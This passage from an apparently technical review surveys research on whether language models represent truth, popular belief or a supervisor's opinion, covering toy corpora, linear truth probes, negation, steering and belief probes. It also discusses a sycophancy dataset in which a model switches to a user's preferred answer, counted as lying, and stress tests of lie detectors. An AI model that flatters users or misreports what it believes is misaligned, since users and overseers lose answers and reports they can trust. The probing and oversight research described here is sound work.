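In the probing experiment, however, the two camps were the same size and equally consistent, so "true" was only a name, and swapping it with "false" would have left the same kind of corpus. The model learned to tell the camps apart, but labeling one of them truthful depended on the researchers' knowledge of which one it was.

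The arithmetic model also computed both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker it was imitating. Probes on its last layer recovered the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79 to 96%, much more often than they recovered the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then picks one to suit the speaker. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they pick. That would make both the truth and popular mistakes easy to bring out.

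### Truthfulness that carries over to new topics

Joshi and colleagues then looked for signs of a truthful persona in Alpaca, a larger model already trained to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. A probe could use Alpaca's activations on the question alone to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, peaked at about 65%, only modestly better than guessing. The researchers think the probe may have detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

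They got a more striking result from fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and testing it on the other 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. The topics were mostly unrelated. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Alpaca also improved on whole categories of question left out of training. Training on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets brought no such gain, so practice with the format doesn't explain it. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, as one would expect if training mostly brings out something the model already has.

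But false answers were also easy to bring out, since training on untruthful answers reduced the truthful share from 39% to 10%. On 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore come from patterns specific to that benchmark, such as "no" often being the right answer. These results suggest that both truth and popular error were salient in Alpaca, but they don't show which of the two a model would learn from labels that mostly fit both.

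Researchers have since applied the idea of personas well beyond truthfulness. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces the idea from the work of Joshi and colleagues to the Persona Selection Model, a 2026 account in which chatbot training selects and refines one of the many personas learned in pretraining.

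### A hidden variable shared by neighbouring statements

The arithmetic corpus named the speaker in every equation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the names and every other stylistic clue. Much like Collin Burns, they propose that true statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones.

As evidence, they cite 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support because an article that correctly reports a cancelled meeting and a cancelled flight would count as containing two "false" events.

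The synthetic corpus has the clustering built in. Each passage has the form *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A hidden variable *T* makes the passage truthful with probability *ρ*, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. The model isn't given *T*, but it can predict the second attribute better by inferring *T* from the first.

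Suppose that 80% of passages are truthful, and that a false attribute is equally likely to be any of 100 wrong ones. The table gives the loss on the second attribute for an ideal model that has memorised every fact. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that attribute.

| | Loss in truthful passages (80%) | Loss in untruthful passages (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
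| Without *T* | 0.22 nats | 6.21 nats | 1.42 nats |
| With *T* | 0 nats | 4.61 nats | 0.92 nats |

Without *T*, the model has to give the correct attribute a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.002, whatever the passage. With *T*, it can be certain in a truthful passage and spread its bets evenly over the wrong attributes in an untruthful one. This saves about 0.50 nats on average. The saving is the entropy for a 20% error rate, so the number of wrong attributes makes no difference to it. (In the paper's own corpus, a random attribute is occasionally the correct one. With 512 attributes, this reduces the saving to 0.497 nats.)

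A model can use a truth feature to improve its predictions only after it has memorised some facts, because "Rome" after "capital of France" signals an untruthful passage only if the model has learned to predict "Paris". In a one-layer transformer trained with 512 subjects and 99% truthful passages, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages. At about the same time, the model stopped confidently predicting the correct second attribute in untruthful passages.

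With 99% truthful passages, the saving is only 0.056 nats, about a ninth of the saving at 80%. This fits the finding that the encoding took longer to appear when errors were rarer. The encoding still appeared at 99.9%. When every passage was truthful, it appeared only in a simplified version of the model with fixed attention.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

The encoding comes from comparing the attribute the model expects with the one in the text. In the simplified version, the layer adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. The subject "capital of France" adds a component for "Paris" and subtracts one for itself. The attribute adds a component for its subject and subtracts one for itself. If the attribute is "Paris", these contributions largely cancel. If it is "Rome", components for Paris, Rome, France and Italy all remain, so the resulting vector is longer.

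A linear classifier can't detect this difference in length, because the leftover components point in different directions for different facts. But the transformer's next step, normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose each vector also has a constant part of length 1, at right angles to the leftover components, which have length 0 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 makes the constant part 1 for the true statement and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the false one. A single threshold on the constant part then separates true from false for every subject.

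The rescaling also helps prediction, because it strengthens the signal for the second attribute in a truthful passage and weakens it in an untruthful one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in the simplified model without normalisation, no linear classifier can separate true from false at the first attribute.

Transformers of up to nine layers, trained on simple factual sentences in English, also memorised first and encoded truth later. However, each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment didn't test whether a feature learned from workplaces would also work for birthplaces, as a general truth feature would have to.

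Tests on Llama 3 8B fit the hypothesis. The probability the model gave to the correct last word of a sentence was 4.55 times as high after true sentences as after two false ones, a difference of 1.52 nats. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy using activations from the middle and later layers. When the researchers shifted the activations in one layer from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct word tended to become more likely, even after false sentences.

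The particular mechanism has less support. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with copies saved throughout training, the truth signal strengthened gradually across many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation produced it. They present their mechanism as one of several ways a truth signal might form.

In this model, "truth" means the attribute that most often follows a subject, and this is the most important point for the comparison with a supervisor's judgment. The errors in the untruthful passages are also scattered. If those passages all gave the same wrong attribute for each subject, an ideal model that had memorised both sets of attributes would have no loss with *T* and a loss of 0.50 nats without it. The saving would be the same as with scattered errors, so training would favour tracking *T* just as much. But *T* would now mark which of two consistent sets of beliefs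 the author held, as in Andreas's encyclopedia, and truth would stand out only by being more common.

### Random errors and a coherent false rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with shared ones. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appears in the corpus twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors are random in one version of the corpus, while in the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem contain the same error, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. Correct and wrong solutions are equally common in both versions, so a model's preference for the correct ones can't come from their frequency.

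Measuring that preference is harder than it looks. The usual test, pair accuracy, asks how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Suppose a model simply copies the corpus frequencies and a random error can take four forms. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong form 12.5%, so the correct solution always wins, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and calculates

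share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(wrong)].

A model that copies the frequencies scores exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model modestly preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors. A model of the same size scored 59.4% when trained on a different corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution. Small models give some probability even to wrong solutions they have never seen, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. A model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% on a similar measure even when its training corpus had no errors.

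No model preferred the correct solutions overall when the false solutions followed a single false rule. The models gave the correct solution the higher probability slightly less than half the time, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When both solutions were the same length, the largest model favored the correct one 49.3% of the time.

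When the errors follow a coherent rule, models favour whichever rule is more common. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. When there were four solutions with random errors for every correct one, the largest model still gave the correct solution a share of 36%, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies.

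The pattern also appeared in ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models favoured the original version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

Krestnikov's own test did not support compression, the explanation in the paper's title. If compression were the cause, models should ignore errors that take a lot of information to describe, like the arbitrary list of 80 exceptions. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that added a number from a table to a product, using tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries. Longer tables take more information to store, so the correct share should have risen with table length, but in the largest model it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the original claim and now treats compression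 only as a motivation for the work.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against one false rule. It fell to 43–45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the models could learn. This drop may partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, though. The correct solution also still had a higher probability than the specific wrong one in the corpus.

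Models failed to filter out most of the false rules in these experiments, but there is an unexplained exception. The table with one entry is also a coherent false rule, since it always adds the same number, yet the correct solution kept a share of 55.6% against it.

### Majority opinion and reliable sources

A model can outperform the people it imitates when they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did this when sampling favoured its most probable moves more strongly, which works like a majority vote among the players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, as with the noisily labelled digits.

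Shared factual errors don't cancel out this way. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that the probability a model gives a statement reflects how often similar statements appear in the corpus, not whether it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) warns that base models may reproduce the many factual errors in large corpora, although later training reduces some common misconceptions.

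Still, a model can learn to trust some sources more than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Separate definitions stated which string stood for which person, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the other tag never did. After further training on new definitions alone, the model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent, grew with model size, and also appeared in models trained from scratch.

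This means a model can favor a true claim even when most sources contradict it. If thousands of forum posts repeat the goldfish story and a few biology pages deny it, the model might give more weight to the biology pages because they are reliable on other matters. But "reliable" here only means consistent with the rest of the corpus. If newspapers and schoolbooks that seem reliable by this measure also repeat the story, the model will learn the same mistake from them.

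A feature that forms in these ways marks agreement with most of the corpus, or with the sources that the rest of the corpus supports, so it should separate truth from scattered errors better than from widely shared ones. Among the 1,000 statements in the earlier example, it should correct the supervisor's 20 random slips. It may or may not correct the 80 popular misconceptions, depending on how well reliable sources have debunked them. A large model's answers may also keep changing during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that successive checkpoints alternate between what is true and what sounds true.

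### Differences between toy corpora and real text

Toy corpora leave out much of what could favour truth, such as the way real facts constrain one another. The belief that Rome is the capital of France conflicts with facts about embassies, train timetables and the history of Italy, whereas a false rule in a synthetic corpus can be wrong without contradicting anything else. When Krestnikov added checks that linked problems of different types, the largest model favoured the correct solution over a coherent error in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. This is some evidence that such links favour truth, but Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here, which can overstate a preference.

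Other simplifications could favour either side. Joshi and colleagues made true and false answers equally easy to compute, but in real text a myth may be simpler than the correct explanation, or a general law simpler than a collection of myths. Their truthful speakers also agreed about nearly everything, unlike real experts. Ravfogel and colleagues drew false attributes evenly from all possible ones, whereas people who get the capital of Australia wrong mostly say Sydney.

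These experiments also omit the step that matters most for salience, which is fine-tuning a model trained on a synthetic corpus on labels from a supervisor who shares some of the corpus's errors. The arithmetic model would suit this test because it already encodes both the true and the false answer, and the experimenter could vary how many of the labels favour each.

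## Probes for truth in the activations of large models

To look for a representation of truth in a model trained on real text, researchers write true and false statements, run the model on them and compare its activations. The activations usually differ, but it is much harder to work out what the difference represents, because true statements also tend to be likely text, to fit their context and to agree with what most people believe.

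### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set out the method that much later work follows. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and began with simple statements that the models were very likely to get right, such as the true statement "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." They used each country about as often in false statements as in true ones, so that a probe couldn't do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

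Each token has its own activations at every layer, so they also had to choose which ones to study. They ran a model on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapping in one saved activation at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, had a large effect. The model seems to gather information about the whole sentence there.

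The simplest way to get a direction from these activations is to average them over the true statements, average them over the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

The probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations, measured from the overall average, point the same way as the probe's direction θ. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the labelled statements as well as possible. This can make the direction a worse guide to how the model represents truth, because if another feature lies partly along the truth direction, logistic regression reduces the interference by tilting away from that feature, and therefore also from the truth direction.

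The last step is to test the probe on a different topic. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows why. Garg trained classifiers only on the words and short runs of letters in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. On comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", they reached 97 to 99% accuracy, presumably because a sentence that opens with a large number is usually true. A near-perfect probe score on those statements is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But a wording classifier trained on the number comparisons got only 49% of the Spanish translations right, while Marks and Tegmark's probes for the two larger models got 97%. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have picked up something that the model computes for both.

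### Truth and likely text

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting likelihood. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of their city statements and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave them. For translations, the correlation was 0.95. A probe that measured only how likely a sentence was would therefore look like an excellent truth probe on both datasets.

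The word "not" reverses the relationship between a statement's probability and its truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between probability and truth was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Yet probes trained on city statements and their negations correctly classified 96% of the negated translations in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

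Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood, using 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes worked on the plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentences were the less likely ones. Together, the two results show fairly convincingly that the truth probes aren't just detecting likelihood, though they could still be detecting popular belief.

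| Statement | True? | Likely as text? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes |
| A goldfish forgets everything within seconds | no | yes | yes |

Truth and common belief differ only in the goldfish example. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out statements like that one, and they acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

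### Why "not" breaks some probes

Probes trained without negated statements often fail on them. Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann found this in earlier truth probes by Azaria and Mitchell. Marks and Tegmark's own probes had the same weakness. When trained only on affirmative statements about cities, they classified 75% of the negated statements correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 70-billion-parameter model, although probes generally transferred better in larger models. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, they were correct 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

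A score of 7% is more informative than 50%, because it means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. Garg's wording classifier scored 0% on the same test. A large first number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false, so a rule based on the number words alone would produce this reversal.

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failures with two directions instead of one. As *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes their account, true and false statements separate along a general truth direction, *t*<sub>G</sub>, whether or not they contain a negation. They also separate along a polarity direction, *t*<sub>P</sub>, but negated statements separate the opposite way from affirmative ones. Marks and Tegmark had plausibly suggested that such a direction represents close association.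 For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so the statement that Beijing is in China is true and its negation is false.

A little algebra shows what follows. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and that going from a false affirmative statement to a true one moves the activations by *a* along *t*<sub>G</sub> and *b* along *t*<sub>P</sub>. For negated statements, the second movement is −*b*. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements points along *a t*<sub>G</sub> + *b t*<sub>P</sub>, so on negated statements the true ones outscore the false ones by

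(*a t*<sub>G</sub> + *b t*<sub>P</sub>) · (*a t*<sub>G</sub> − *b t*<sub>P</sub>) = *a*² − *b*².

The probe transfers to negated statements if the general direction is stronger, labels them backwards if the polarity direction is stronger, and performs at chance if the two are equal. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity direction and leaves the general one, which would explain why adding negations to the training data helps so much.

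### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis and colleagues found that whether the general or the polarity direction is stronger depends on the layer. They trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and repeated the tests on three other instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 7 of the main model, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

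The probes behaved much as the algebra predicts. Poulis and colleagues score them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. Probes trained on simple city statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Two teams that probe the same model at different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether truth generalises, and they couldn't tell from a high score on the training topic which layer to trust.

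They also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. The simplest tasks used one city fact, a negated city fact, or two facts joined by "and". Harder ones involved counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A third group had equations with one, two or three operations, where the false answers were off by at most ten. These are some of the results at layer 25:

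| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step equations | The three simplest city tasks (average) | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step equations | Three-step equations | below 0.65 |

Transfer from arithmetic to geography is impressive because the two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary, and popular opinion about sums rarely differs from the right answer. The probe is therefore less likely to have simply learned which phrases are familiar.

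The failures are harder to interpret. A model can check a list of two cities one at a time, but from three cities onwards it has to count, and probe scores drop at that point. Poulis and colleagues treat this as a limit on truth directions, but they didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it could equally be a limit on the models. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have counted how many of five cities are in Germany by the time it reaches the full stop, and no probe can recover a result that the model hasn't computed. Either way, this is bad news for anyone who hopes that a student will report the truth on hard questions, because the truth-tracking feature is strongest on facts that a supervisor could easily look up.

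Instructions in the prompt also affect the probes. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:", the probe directions for the simplest city tasks were almost at right angles to those found without an instruction. Different wordings of the instruction gave directions similar to one another. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly to simple city facts without the instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A nonsense prefix of the same length ("Green table running bright") changed the direction less and didn't bring the same improvement. Asking about correctness apparently makes the model represent different kinds of truth more similarly, so the salience of truth depends on the prompt here as well.

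### One truth direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that when a probe trained on topic A fails on topic B, the model doesn't necessarily have a separate notion of truth for each topic. The probe may have picked up a blend of a general direction and one that works only for A, and the second can make it fail on B.

Researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But probes trained on the five kinds of statement barely beat guessing on a dataset of sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To build that dataset, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a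 biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so at least one direction worked for all of them.

It's debatable whether every switch was a lie, because an expert's opinion is a decent reason to change one's mind. But the comparison with base models is useful. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. Most other recent probing results come from chat or instruction-tuned models, so they may understate how unified the representation of truth is right after pretraining.

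Ying and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the angles between probes that many papers report. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 of them, so the ordinary angle between two probes mostly reflects dimensions that don't affect any score. Two probes can therefore look unrelated by this measure and still agree on most statements. The cosine of the ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Weighting each direction by how much the activations varied along it raised this to 98%.

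### Context, training text and popular belief

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that putting a premise before a statement can change how a truth probe classifies it. This fits the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which a truth direction formed because true statements tended to appear near other true ones. A probe's score therefore partly measures how well a statement fits the text before it, so researchers who want to measure what a model has learned about a subject should present the statement alone.

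The direction may also follow whatever the model has been trained to accept. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models that had learned false facts through fine-tuning or from the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the probes often classified the false fact as true. They often did the same in the original model, so part of the result is probably due to the probes handling the question format badly. Some lie-detector studies avoid the issue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, discards every question on which the model's usual answer is wrong, so its probes can't distinguish the truth from the model's own belief.

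Probes that seem to detect truth may instead detect popular belief. This is the most important alternative to test when comparing truth with a supervisor's judgment, but good tests seem to be scarce. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are the obvious material for them. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained probes on TruthfulQA's questions and answers and found that a second direction, orthogonal to the best one, also performed better than chance.

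*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the needed test. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and used this direction to choose among answers to new questions. A direction from ARC, a set of school science questions, carried over to related subjects in a broader exam benchmark but not to TruthfulQA. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA chose the right answer 72 to 81% of the time in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 29 to 40% for picking the most probable answer.

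This result suggests that the model represents the truth about misconceptions separately from the truth about school science. That would weaken the hope that a student could learn truth from easy questions and apply it where its supervisor is mistaken. But a flaw in TruthfulQA could explain some of the result. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated right from wrong answers in its two-choice version with 68.9% accuracy, using six surface features and without looking at the question. The number of negations mattered most, because the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. A direction learned from fifty TruthfulQA examples could easily favour denials, and there is no reason to expect this of a direction learned from ARC. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs whose surface features were most revealing, which left 476 questions on which the six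 features do little better than chance. Repeating the experiment on those questions would be a fairer test.

Another approach uses mistakes that people have since given up. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, wrote false statements that people of a given era would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They paired these with false statements on similar topics that the same people would have rejected. Both sets are false, so a direction that separates them has to follow what those people believed. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the cosine between that direction and a truth direction trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements was −0.003. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.01, so the belief and truth directions looked unrelated.

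That is evidence against truth probes following anything people have ever widely believed. It is weaker than the number makes it seem, partly because it relies on the ordinary angle, which Ying and colleagues found to be a poor guide. Sturgeon and colleagues' figures also imply that the original model placed the once-believed falsehoods at about 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the average for plainly false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They warn that the probe may be following coherence or likelihood. The bigger limitation is that almost nobody believes in the aether now, so a probe that followed modern opinion would also have passed.

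The missing experiment would be to train a probe on uncontroversial statements and test it on current misconceptions that the model answers correctly, with matched numbers of denials among the true and false statements. The algebra for negation applies again, with popular belief in place of polarity. Truth and belief agree on uncontroversial statements, so a mean-difference probe would point along a combination of the two features. They disagree on misconceptions, where the true statements would outscore the false ones by *a*² − *b*², where *a* is now the strength of the truth feature and *b* that of the belief feature. If the probe labelled the true statements false and the false ones true, that would show that belief is the stronger feature in the activations. Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient when activations vary a lot along it, so the test would directly compare the salience of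 truth and popular belief in their sense.

### From decoding to use

A successful probe shows that truth is linearly decodable at one layer and token, for one kind of prompt, but not that the model uses it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) proves a version of this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. If such a network treats two groups of inputs differently, their activations must be linearly separable at some layer. But separable activations don't imply that the network treats the groups differently, because a later layer can map both to the same output.

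Changing the activations is a better test of whether a model uses a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracted it from those for true ones. They measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gave for the opposite kind of translation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mean-difference directions trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for false translations and 0.97 for true ones. Logistic directions trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

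A direction that influences a model's answers doesn't necessarily represent truth either. The mean-difference direction from the likelihood control scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, despite being a bad truth classifier overall. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated in the translations. When Ying and colleagues tried to push Llama 8B towards correct answers to factual questions, most directions specific to one kind of truth helped slightly, but their most general direction made the answers slightly worse. The direction that best detects truth across many subjects may not be one that the model uses to answer.

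In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the prompt asked the model to label statements as true or false and included correct examples, so the results apply less directly to fine-tuning. A student fine-tuned on a supervisor's labels might learn to use the same truth direction, or any other feature that predicts those labels. The earlier results on simpler features give some reason to expect that whichever feature is easier to decode will have an advantage, but a truth probe measures only how easily truth can be decoded. To find out whether a feature that predicts the supervisor's labels is easier to decode, researchers need a second probe, trained on the same activations to predict what a particular person would say.

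## Probes for what a particular person believes

A probe for someone's beliefs can easily mislead. In the example of 1,000 statements, the supervisor's opinion is correct on 920, so a probe that tracked only the truth would still predict that opinion 92% of the time. To show that a model also has a feature that predicts the supervisor's opinion, researchers need statements on which truth and belief are uncorrelated. They can get such statements simply by using stories in which somebody misses an important event.

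### The beliefs of a story's character

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories with two versions each. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to each version and ran Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the text.

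| Noor sees the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

A probe that tracked only the facts would score 50% on Noor's belief in these cases. The researchers trained one probe for the facts and another for the character's belief on each attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The best head scored 97.8% on the facts and 78.3% on the belief. Many heads encoded the facts, but on most heads the belief probe did no better than chance. Some heads encoded both, and on the best of these a single probe identified the right combination of truth and belief 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

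The facts were therefore easier to decode, but the belief is also harder to compute, because the model has to combine what happened to the milk with whether Noor saw it. Even if the model hadn't combined them, a linear probe could reach 75% by getting three of the four rows right, but it would then score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other. The best head scored 81% when the character saw the event and 76% when the character missed it, so it probably encoded the combination.

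The model's own answers were also biased towards the facts. When Zhu and colleagues asked it what a character believed, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change but only 33% if the character had missed it. Shifting the activations along the belief direction didn't help. Shifting them along a direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised accuracy to 66% when the character had missed the change, but lowered it to 85% when the character had seen it. The researchers suspect that a strong signal for the facts had been masking the belief.

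Later work found similar features in other models. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024) probed Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes for other people's beliefs did better on larger models, and fine-tuning helped even more. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, added control tasks to rule out confounds. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads that encode a character's belief in a model that also processes video. But according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs shift even with prompt changes that shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

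All this could reflect chat training, so evidence from base models is especially useful. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested models' predictions, not their activations, at different points in pretraining. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. If the text continued "David thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model gave the garage the higher probability more often than not. If it continued "David goes to get the wine from the", the model usually favoured the fridge, although David had no way of knowing the wine was there.

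The word "thinks" also made the model more likely to choose the garage when David had watched the wine being moved. The model seems to have learned that people often write "thinks" when somebody is mistaken. During pretraining, it generally learned to report an object's location earlier and better than it learned to predict a character's false belief.

In stories, the facts appear to be more salient than a character's belief, both in probes and in a base model's predictions. This may not hold for a supervisor's beliefs, because a model can infer Noor's mistake only from the story, whereas the goldfish myth appears thousands of times in its training data.

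### Alice's answers and Bob's errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a systematic error into models to compare it with the truth. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a rule that was often wrong when it contained "Bob".

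| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Contradict, if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

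For example, a model should accept "36 + 42 = 78" for Alice and reject it for Bob, who accepts 88. The researchers know how both characters would answer every question, so they can look for both answers in the same activations. They can also distinguish either answer from the one the model is about to give, which a probe might detect instead.

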